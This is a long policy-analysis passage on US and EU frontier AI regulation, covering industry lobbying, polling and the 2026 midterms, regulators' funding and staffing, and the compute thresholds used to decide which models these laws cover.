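Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen if they lead a push for regulation. Changing election results may be a secondary purpose. If the signal works, state legislators will drop bills without the public hearing about it. An analyst could check whether fewer legislators sponsored frontier bills after the attacks on Bores, though other events in 2026 would also have affected those decisions.

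Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that industries tend to get the policies they pay for, and that AI companies' gifts to Trump after the 2024 election brought clear returns. The timing is weak evidence for this, because Trump had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI before he received the gifts. Companies and investors also lobbied for preemption in 2025 and didn't get it. Most federal AI bills have failed, but this doesn't show that lobbying was the cause, since most bills on any subject fail.

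Research on other subjects suggests that money buys access more reliably than it buys results. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), a campaign group requested meetings with 191 congressional offices. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the request said that the constituents attending were donors. A study of 98 policy issues by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) found only a weak link between a side's resources and whether it won. An analyst should therefore expect companies to get their amendments heard, but be more cautious about predicting that they will get what they want.

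### What a company's support is worth

Supporters of a bill often cite a developer's endorsement as proof that the industry can comply. The endorsement is reasonable evidence of this, because the company knows its own costs and will have to follow the rule. Khan thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's blueprint that a government could set up fastest, because developers' existing reports and SB 53 already provide templates.

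Critics see the same endorsement as a sign that the rule requires nothing new. Khan also notes that under the blueprint a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to leave out. ARI goes further and argues that neither existing laws nor the proposals at the time required developers' safety practices to be adequate.

Both readings can be correct. A law that only requires what a company already does still prevents the company from stopping later, and ARI says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments or worked around them. An analyst can judge how much a law adds by asking what the company would have to do differently in the first year and which provisions the company asked the sponsor to remove. A company's support for a power that could be used against it is stronger evidence of sincerity than its support for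 a reporting duty. By that standard, Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases is more convincing than OpenAI's proposal, though Anthropic might also expect to pass the tests more easily than its rivals.

A bill's sponsor has to decide how much to give up for a company's support. The hypothetical audit bill in the first section had a 0.072 chance of working overall. Suppose that developers would support it if they could release a model whenever the auditor missed a deadline, and that their support would raise its chance of adoption to 0.50 and its chance of implementation to 0.80. The sponsor should accept the change if the weakened bill has more than a 0.18 chance of being effective. That chance depends mainly on how often the auditors would be late.

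## When does public concern change votes?

Most Americans worry about AI and want the government to do more about it, but Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by the November 2026 elections. Legislators can ignore a majority fairly safely if its members care more about other things. An analyst therefore needs to know how much people care about an issue (its salience) as well as which side they take.

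Suppose that in a district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 support an AI bill and 20,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 6% of the opponents would change their vote over the bill, a legislator loses 1,200 votes by backing it and only 700 by opposing it. If an accident then raises the share of supporters who would change their vote to 3%, the legislator loses 2,100 votes by opposing the bill. The legislator now has good reason to back it, although nobody has changed their mind about the bill.

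### Quiet and loud issues

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business usually wins when few voters are following an issue and loses much of its advantage when many are. He studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeovers can put many people out of work, but the rules are technical and rarely interest voters. Managers had better lobbyists than anyone else, and politicians with little to gain from learning the subject deferred to managers' expertise. Managers had more trouble protecting executive pay, which voters understood and resented.

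AI developers could have more influence over technical questions that few voters follow than over questions voters can judge without expert help. Hardly any voter will have a view on whether a "safety incident" includes a near miss, and the staff who draft the definition may need developers to explain how their systems fail. But residents don't need a developer's expertise to oppose a data center next door. Even when public anger forces a legislature to pass a bill, companies can still shape the definitions in it.

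Research on American policy suggests that majority support is often not enough for a policy to be adopted. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared opinion and policy on 39 questions across the 50 states. The more a state's residents supported a policy, the more likely the state was to have it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time. Both can be true because a state may adopt a policy at 70% support but not at 55%. Policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues.

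Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 proposed changes in national policy and found that the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on whether a change was adopted, once they accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups. Critics have replied that middle-income and affluent Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway. Either way, 65% support in a poll doesn't mean a 65% chance of passage.

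### What Americans think about AI

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Other pollsters get similar results with different wording. In February, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults chose "too quickly" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% weren't sure. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) said "too quickly". In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys, and all of them found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

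Answers about catastrophe depend much more on the question. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% were concerned that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end the human race. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll in which 27% of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely. These results don't contradict one another, because people can be concerned about an outcome they think unlikely. But a campaigner who quotes only the 73% will give legislators an exaggerated idea of how many people expect a disaster.

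People who agree that AI should be developed carefully may disagree about who should oversee it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the US ahead of countries like China. This is fairly strong evidence of support for caution, because the question included the main argument for speed. But the same voters split over who should oversee AI, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. A sponsor of federal preemption therefore can't count everyone who preferred careful development as a supporter.

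### How highly voters rank AI

The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and was still 52% in June 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

AI's rank among voters' priorities is harder to trace, because pollsters have changed the list of issues and often ask about data centers instead of AI. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words, and in 2023 hardly anyone named AI. In an October 2026 NBC poll, 3% of voters chose AI data centers as the most important issue. That puts the issue near the bottom of voters' priorities, but Britschgi (2026) points out in *It Was a Data Center Election After All* that nobody would have given that answer in 2024.

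Jain's poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026 shows that fear of AI can have little to do with how high voters rank it as an issue. Only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, while only about 2% thought extinction likely and included it. So roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction ranked AI that high, barely more than the rate among all voters. The others may think the danger is distant or that politicians can't do anything about it. Some may also call extinction "likely" in a survey without the belief affecting what they do.

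### Why polls on named bills mislead

Most voters have never heard of the bill a poll asks about, but many will give an opinion anyway. When George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, about a third took a position on it. Real AI bills are not much better known. Eileen Yam, who studies attitudes to technology at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that her team avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias" and often offers "not sure" as an answer, which up to about a fifth of people choose on some questions. Without that option, many of those people would say they support or oppose the proposal.

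People who know nothing else about a bill have to rely on the pollster's description. In August 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that 70% of Californians supported SB 1047 and 13% opposed it. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% opposed. The Chamber's pollster warned respondents of large fines for small start-ups, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom could learn very little from either figure about how voters would react to his veto.

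Even a poll that describes a proposal fairly leaves out the campaign that opponents would run. In 2012, a California ballot measure to label genetically modified food had about 60% support in September polls. Its opponents then spent some $45 million, much of it on advertisements about cost, and the measure lost with just under 49% of the vote. Support for data centers similarly falls when pollsters mention higher energy bills. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% would support a new data center in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50.

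Support for an audit law might fall in the same way if voters heard that it would slow medical research or help China. A pollster could test this by giving a random half of the sample a neutral summary of the bill, and the other half the same summary with each side's best argument. The poll should then ask whether a legislator's vote on the bill would affect the respondent's own vote. If support remains high among those who heard the arguments, but almost nobody says the bill would affect their vote, legislators can still safely ignore it despite its popularity.

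### What the midterms showed

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) puts that side's share of all the votes at 73%. Ballotpedia's narrower count is 40 of 41 (cited in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These were mostly small places, with about 260,000 votes in total, and many voted on measures because residents were already angry. But the margins were large in both Democratic and Republican areas.

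Poll results on whether data centers affected the vote for Congress depend on how pollsters ask. The last figure in the table comes from Mills, and the others come from Lundry.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, asked directly | Candidates' positions on data centers influenced vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centers a crucial or major factor | 56% |
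| TrueDot, after a yes-or-no question | The same influence, with people who first said "no" counted as uninfluenced | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers "crucial" | About 25% |
| TrueDot | Data centers the most important issue | 3% (14th of 15 issues) |
| Cygnal | AI as what drove the vote | 1% |

OpenAI paid for the TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters and, because it wants data centers, has an interest in low numbers. But the pollster randomly assigned people to one of two versions of the influence question, so the 24-point gap between the versions shows how much wording matters, regardless of who paid. People asked how much something influenced them tend to say it had some influence, but far fewer do if they can first say it had none.

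The high figures also look less impressive when compared with those for other issues. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Associated Press' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

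It is also unclear how much the issue helped Democrats. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that most voters who opposed data centers backed Democratic candidates, but Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers in the first place. A poll publicised by a climate group gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). But in September, voters trusted Republicans slightly more on AI as a whole (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026).

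Britschgi notes that Democrats who led their advertising with data centers tended to do worse than those who didn't. He suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue no longer separated them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more likely to try the message. If Britschgi is right, voters changed policy without changing how they voted. PBS News reported that some governors had already halted tax breaks for new data centers. Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania both grew more sceptical of data centers as their elections approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won, so the results alone don't show that voters influenced both of them.

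### Which parts of AI voters care about

Data centers became a prominent public issue in less than a year. The share of Americans who opposed having one built within three miles of their home rose from 28% in January 2026 to half by October, according to Politico's *Data center backlash builds as midterms near* (2026). In the TrueDot survey, the main worry was higher electricity bills, named by 23%, while 15% were most worried about harm from AI itself. Lundry concludes that data centers were the part of the affordability problem that voters could see and vote against.

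Jobs may become the next loud issue. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll released in March, found that about seven in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan worry about the careers they were just starting. But he said at a Newsweek event that policymakers don't yet have robust answers. Until there is a specific proposal for voters to support, they can't easily punish a legislator for opposing it.

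Concern about children is broad too. In YouGov's general technology survey, 79% of respondents were concerned about technology's effects on children's development. The issue probably influences Congress more than its rank among voters' priorities suggests, because parents can describe a specific harm and few legislators want to be seen opposing them. Ted Cruz gave child safety as his reason for delaying the Senate's work on frontier models.

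In Jain's poll, catastrophic risk has the weakest link to voting, though it is the main subject of most frontier bills. Sponsors of those bills can't assume that anger about data centers will turn into support for them. In the local votes, bans on data centers of any size averaged 78% support, while procedural rules that never mentioned data centers averaged 51%. An audit requirement for AI developers resembles the procedural rules more than the bans. People who reject a data center also don't necessarily want AI development to stop. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 29% would support a data center within ten miles of their home and 40% would oppose one. But 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, and 27% favored a pause (CNBC figures, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)). A Republican legislator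 who relied on these voters could side with the larger group on both issues by voting to restrict data centers and against a halt to AI development.

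## Can the responsible agency carry out the rule?

A law passed because voters are angry still needs officials to carry it out after the anger fades. The formula in the first section gives this step its own probability, P(implemented if adopted). An analyst can estimate it by counting the agreements officials will still need, then checking whether the agency has the money, staff and legal power to act.

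### Seventy agreements

In *Implementation* (1973), the American political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied a federal plan to create jobs in Oakland, California. In 1966 the Economic Development Administration committed about $23 million to public works there, and almost nobody opposed the plan. Three years later the agency had spent only about $3 million. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the plan needed, which they called clearances. If each has the same chance p, and none affects the others, the chance of getting them all is p⁷⁰:

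| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 93% |
| 99% | 49% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.06% |

As with the Senate bill's five potential blockers, multiplying the probabilities gives too low a figure when the decisions are connected. If the president wants a testing programme, a dozen officials who answer to him will probably all approve it. In the extreme case where all 70 people decide the same way, if each has a 95% chance of approving the programme, the chance that they all approve it is also 95%.

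The calculation also treats a refusal as final. Bowen's *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) shows four ways officials can improve their chances. They can ask again after a refusal. If each request has an independent 95% chance, asking each person up to twice raises the chance per agreement to 99.75% and the chance of all 70 from 3% to 84%. Officials can also package agreements together. Ten packages, each with a 95% chance, have a 60% chance of all succeeding. Officials can also start a bandwagon, so that early agreements make later ones more likely, or cut the parts of the policy that need the most approvals.

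Some programmes do worse than the arithmetic implies because it doesn't account for time. Reaching 70 agreements one after another, at three weeks each, takes about four years, and there may be a new president by then. One hostile official at the top can also turn many likely approvals into refusals at once.

The model's inputs are another weakness. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander) examined how sensitive the model is to them and the evidence for the probabilities people choose. Nobody can reliably tell a 95% chance of agreement from a 99% one, yet the difference moves the result from 3% to 49%. The early research may also have made failure look more common than it is. *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation* (Sabatier, 1986) noted that most early American studies examined a single case and were partly motivated by the perceived failures of 1960s social programmes. An analyst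 should therefore use the count to identify whose agreement a law needs, and be wary of the percentage.

### What moves an agency

An agency that receives a new duty without new money has to take staff from its other work. The US Congress may authorise an agency to spend a certain amount in one law, but the agency gets none of it until Congress provides the money in a separate appropriations law. A sponsor can therefore announce a $100 million programme that later receives less money or none.

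Agency heads may also resist a task they would have to share because, as James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989), they often value control over their own work more than a larger budget. AI affects the work of many departments. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the government's response to new cyber issues, but Lawfare found it unclear whether that office was leading the response to Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

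AI experts are expensive to hire. IFP, a Washington think tank, based its estimates for federal AI testers on a salary of $195,200, the top of the government's general pay scale in Washington. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times as much. An agency without such experts has to rely on the companies it oversees to explain their own models.

Fear of blame can push officials to delay or stay silent, depending on their powers. An official who licenses a model that criminals then use in an attack will have to explain the decision to Congress, while one who holds back a harmless model for six months will face complaints mainly from its developer. A body that only publishes test results may be tempted to withhold alarming ones, because they may anger both the developer and the White House, and few people will notice if they never appear.

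The risk of litigation makes agencies cautious too. A regulator that expects a lawsuit may write a narrower rule and spend longer collecting evidence for it, and a court can suspend the rule anyway.

### Two tests for four kinds of rule

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether a rule could be followed and enforced, not whether Congress would adopt it. A rule is technically feasible if engineers agree on how to do what it requires. It is institutionally feasible if the executive branch has the capacity to develop and implement it.

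A rule can fail the technical test because the technology doesn't exist. Guha and colleagues give the example of reliable watermarks for AI-written text, which experts disputed when they wrote. A rule can also fail because experts disagree about what its goal means, as they do with fairness, or because the available methods achieve one goal at the expense of another. They applied both tests to the four most common proposals:

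| Proposal | Technical problem | Institutional problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | The agency needs experts to decide what is relevant and verify it |
| Registration | The criteria for registering may not track risk | Large numbers of models, evasion, and coordination between agencies |
| Licensing | It is hard to set one standard for a model with many uses | Supervision and enforcement |
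| Auditing | It is hard to find uniform criteria that auditors can apply | Keeping auditors independent |

Better testing methods may make the technical problems easier, but they won't give an agency the legal power to see a model or stop an auditor from wanting to please the client who pays. The table also shows why a disclosure law can be easier to start than to enforce. A state can begin collecting safety plans with a few staff and an email address, but noticing that a plan leaves out an important danger requires people who could have written the plan themselves.

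Guha and colleagues wrote that no agency had the position or resources to audit AI systems, and they advised against creating a new super-agency. They preferred to start with measures that would give the government more information, such as reports of harmful incidents.

### CAISI's capacity to test models

Most recent federal proposals for frontier models give some role to CAISI, which now has a new name and the acronym CAISSI. Its annual funding is far below most estimates of what it needs:

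| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| Total for 2026, with half of a two-year $10 million loan | About $15 million |
| President's request for fiscal year 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| IFP's estimate for all the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan | $84 million |

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing power. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write CAISI into law, has said the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

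Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of the UK institute's. The two ratios differ mostly because of whether CAISI's total includes the loan.

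Besides its funding problem, CAISI can't require a developer to hand over a model. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and the Trump administration later renegotiated them. In May 2026 CAISI announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release, according to the Miami Herald's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes these agreements as voluntary. CAISI needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased American model, though it can download and test an open-weight Chinese model without permission, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

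CAISI's findings have also had little visible effect. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Mythos days before the government restricted it, but the decision resulted from a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with three of their 2026 models list vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some findings privately.

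The White House has added to these difficulties. In April 2026 it removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and Senator Budd urged the White House in a letter to let the research appear (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By November CAISI still had no permanent head, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people told the Associated Press that this arrangement could politicise the findings, while others thought being closer to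 the president might bring more money.

CAISI has turned to private partners for some of its work. Scale AI published a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge through such a partnership in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This saves CAISI the cost of building the test. But Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so Scale may not be independent, a concern Guha and colleagues raised about auditors.

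These weaknesses were visible from the start, since the Biden administration created the body in 2023 without a statute or any power over companies. Its critics therefore never had to change a law to weaken it. Obernolte's bill would give the body a legal basis, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that the bill had cleared committee. Some members wanted to authorise far more money, but a procedural rule capped the amount at $20 million, less than the president had requested.

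CAISI's size affects every proposal that depends on it, including OpenAI's plan to let developers release a model if CAISI misses the testing deadline. Under that plan, if CAISI could test ten models a year and developers submitted fifteen, a third of the models would be released untested without anyone breaking the law.

### Missing standards in the EU

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. Duties for AI in products that already needed safety approval, such as medical devices, were due a year later.

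The Act describes these duties in broad terms. For example, a high-risk system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level. Two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were supposed to turn such phrases into technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the matching parts of the Act. Without those standards, each company has to guess what a regulator will accept.

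The European Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and by late 2025 they were aiming for the end of 2026, after the first duties were due to start. The Commission couldn't fix the delay by hiring more people, because most European standards are written by volunteers, many of them employed by affected companies. It had planned more than 140 staff for its new AI Office, but that office mainly supervises general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, and many governments were late in naming those authorities.

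Legislators could foresee this risk when they adopted the Act, since European standards often take three years or more. As a remedy, they let the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards didn't arrive.

Companies used the delay to ask for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The next day, a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. But in November the Commission, which had not used its power to write specifications, proposed a pause itself in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The final amendment moved the two dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, a delay of 16 months for the first group and 12 for the second. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital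 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The missing standards were a real problem, so the delay doesn't show that the companies' argument was a pretext. But the Omnibus also relaxed some duties that had little to do with standards. Reopening the law helped supporters of stricter rules too, since legislators used the same amendment to ban apps that make fake nude images.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on time in August 2025, although the code of practice that explains them was about two months late. These duties cover far fewer companies than the Act's high-risk duties, and one central office supervises them, so a forecaster could have given them a better chance of starting on schedule.

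### Colorado's changing start date

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical care. Companies that built or used them would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

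That gave companies and the state more than twenty months to prepare, and opponents as long to change the law. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that Polis and other leaders called for reform immediately after the law passed. Attempts to amend it in the 2025 session failed. In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to close a budget gap of roughly $750 million. Legislators again couldn't agree on amendments, so they moved the start date to June 30, 2026. Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reports that Polis was worried about high costs for businesses and for state and local governments, which use such systems themselves.

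Elon Musk's company xAI then sued, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27, 2026, a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Less than three weeks later Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 law never took effect.

The new law starts on January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the impact assessments, and relies mostly on disclosure (Duball, *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*). Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The new law will probably be easier for the state to administer, because an official can check for a missing notice much more easily than judge whether a company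 took reasonable care.

Even so, businesses asked for more time in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the date the duties begin. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules. On November 20, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date.

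Enforcement may start later than that, because the court's stay also covers the new law, as LawFuel reported in June. Once the state finishes its rules, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction, and the stay lasts until 14 days after the court decides. If the state finished its rules on December 15, xAI could file as late as January 12. The law would already be in force by then, but the attorney general could not yet enforce it.

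A forecaster could have predicted trouble in May 2024, when the governor signed the law despite having doubts about it, and it wasn't due to take effect for nearly two years. The lawsuit was harder to predict. The state's capacity to carry out the law was probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of political support, though the cost of compliance gave opponents a respectable reason to ask for a delay.

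### Can capacity come after the law?

Supporters of a strong rule can reply that agencies rarely have the staff for a job before a law gives it to them. Legislators don't like to pay experts to prepare for duties that may never exist, and good candidates don't want to join an office with no power. If every bill had to wait for a capable agency, few new kinds of regulation would start.

For example, in 1962 the US Congress required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, including thousands already on the market. The Food and Drug Administration didn't have enough people to review them, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to organise panels of outside experts. The agency had dealt with most of the drugs by 1984. The mandate did create the capacity to review the drugs, but some ineffective ones stayed on sale for years during the review.

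The UK began by building capacity. Ministers put £100 million into a frontier AI taskforce in 2023, and the institute that grew out of it still has no direct regulatory powers. Ministers with a secure parliamentary majority can build capacity this way much more easily than a US agency that depends on Congress for its annual funding.

In the United States, a serious incident may lead to both the law and the funding to carry it out. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that interest in strengthening CAISI might rise suddenly after "some scary thing happens". Supporters who wait for the agency to improve could miss that opportunity. Suppose an audit bill has a 20% chance of adoption now and a 40% chance of implementation if it passes. Waiting two years for a better agency would raise the chance of implementation to 70% but cut the chance of adoption to 10%, because the public would be paying less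 attention. The bill would then have an 8% chance of producing a working audit system if supporters act now, and a 7% chance if they wait.

A bill's drafters can improve the first figure by funding the agency through fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund many of the FDA's reviewers, and an AI law could charge frontier developers for testing in the same way. The sponsor also has to decide what happens when the agency is late in finishing its tests. If developers may release their models anyway, they have little reason to help the agency get more staff. If they must wait, they have a reason to lobby for its budget, but they will also fight the bill much harder.

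## Why did lawmakers adopt compute thresholds?

An agency with a few dozen staff can't examine every AI model, so legislators have to choose which models a law covers. Since 2023 they have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which cover models trained with more than a set number of operations. These thresholds were easy to adopt, but by the end of 2026 some of the strongest models fell below the usual American threshold.

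### How to count the operations

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text. For each token, each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction. It takes part in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model. This gives a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

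Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations. That is nearly four times a threshold of 10^25 but 38% of a threshold of 10^26. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to take the same model past 10^26.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, so the rule must be adjusted to count only the active ones. The rule also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards good answers.

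The number of operations can be converted roughly into a cost. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At a rental price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford $14 million but probably not $140 million.

### The triggers compared

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the order's threshold was several times higher than the compute used to train the leading models at the time. Two months later, EU negotiators chose a threshold of 10^25, which GPT-4 exceeded according to those estimates.

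| Rule | Compute trigger | Added test | Fine-tuning and earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | 10^23 for basic duties, 10^25 for the strictest | None, but the AI Office can designate smaller models | Added together |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million | Separate trigger for fine-tuning a covered model: 3 × 10^25 and over $10 million |
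| SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the fullest duties | Added together |
| RAISE Act, earlier version | 10^26 | Computing cost over $100 million | Separate trigger for models distilled from larger ones: $5 million |
| RAISE Act, final version | 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million | Broadly as in SB 53 |

Distillation means training a small model on the output of a larger one. CSIS thinks New York's legislators added a distillation trigger because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model, and then dropped it because other techniques might produce small, dangerous models that it would not cover.

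### Why the number was easy to accept

A developer decides how much computing power to buy before training starts, so its lawyers can tell early whether a law with a compute threshold will apply. As introduced in February 2024, SB 1047 also covered models likely to match the benchmark scores of a model trained with 10^26 operations that year. Critics objected that developers might not know whether they were covered until they had finished training. Amendments removed the clause and added the $100 million cost test. SB 53 makes the preference for certainty explicit. Each year the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can apply them before training, how simple they are, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

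Lawmakers also worried about small firms, which a compute threshold alone might not keep exempt, because training gets cheaper every year. In July 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the figure was $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold still has to publish a short report on each frontier model.

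A high threshold also leaves few companies with a direct reason to fight the bill. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025), the sponsor's office described SB 53 as a requirement for "the largest AI companies". In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI knew of only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

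Companies below a compute threshold may still object if they depend on companies above it. Start-ups that adapt other companies' models opposed SB 1047 partly because they feared developers would stop releasing models openly. The bill's separate threshold for fine-tuning was meant to reassure them that ordinary adaptations wouldn't make them responsible for a covered model, but many opposed the bill anyway.

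CSIS reports that national governments in Europe were reluctant to put any duties on frontier developers. The Commission expected the 10^25 threshold to cover GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Both are American, which may have made the threshold easier to accept for governments with AI companies of their own.

The remaining objection was that any fixed number goes out of date. The Institute for Law & AI raised it in its *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), even while defending thresholds as a way to keep rules narrow. Drafters answered by presenting the number as temporary. Order 14110's figure of 10^26 was to apply only until the commerce secretary defined a replacement, and the European Commission can change the EU's figure unless Parliament or the Council objects. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have had a state agency update the definition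 by regulation every year from 2027. In its findings for SB 53 (2025), the Legislature wrote that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

SB 53 provides less scope for revising its compute threshold than SB 1047 did. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly (2025), a July 2025 draft let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. The final law provides only for recommendations, the first due by January 1, 2027. Changing the threshold therefore requires another bill, which committee chairs or the governor could block, just as they could have blocked SB 53.

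### What the threshold misses

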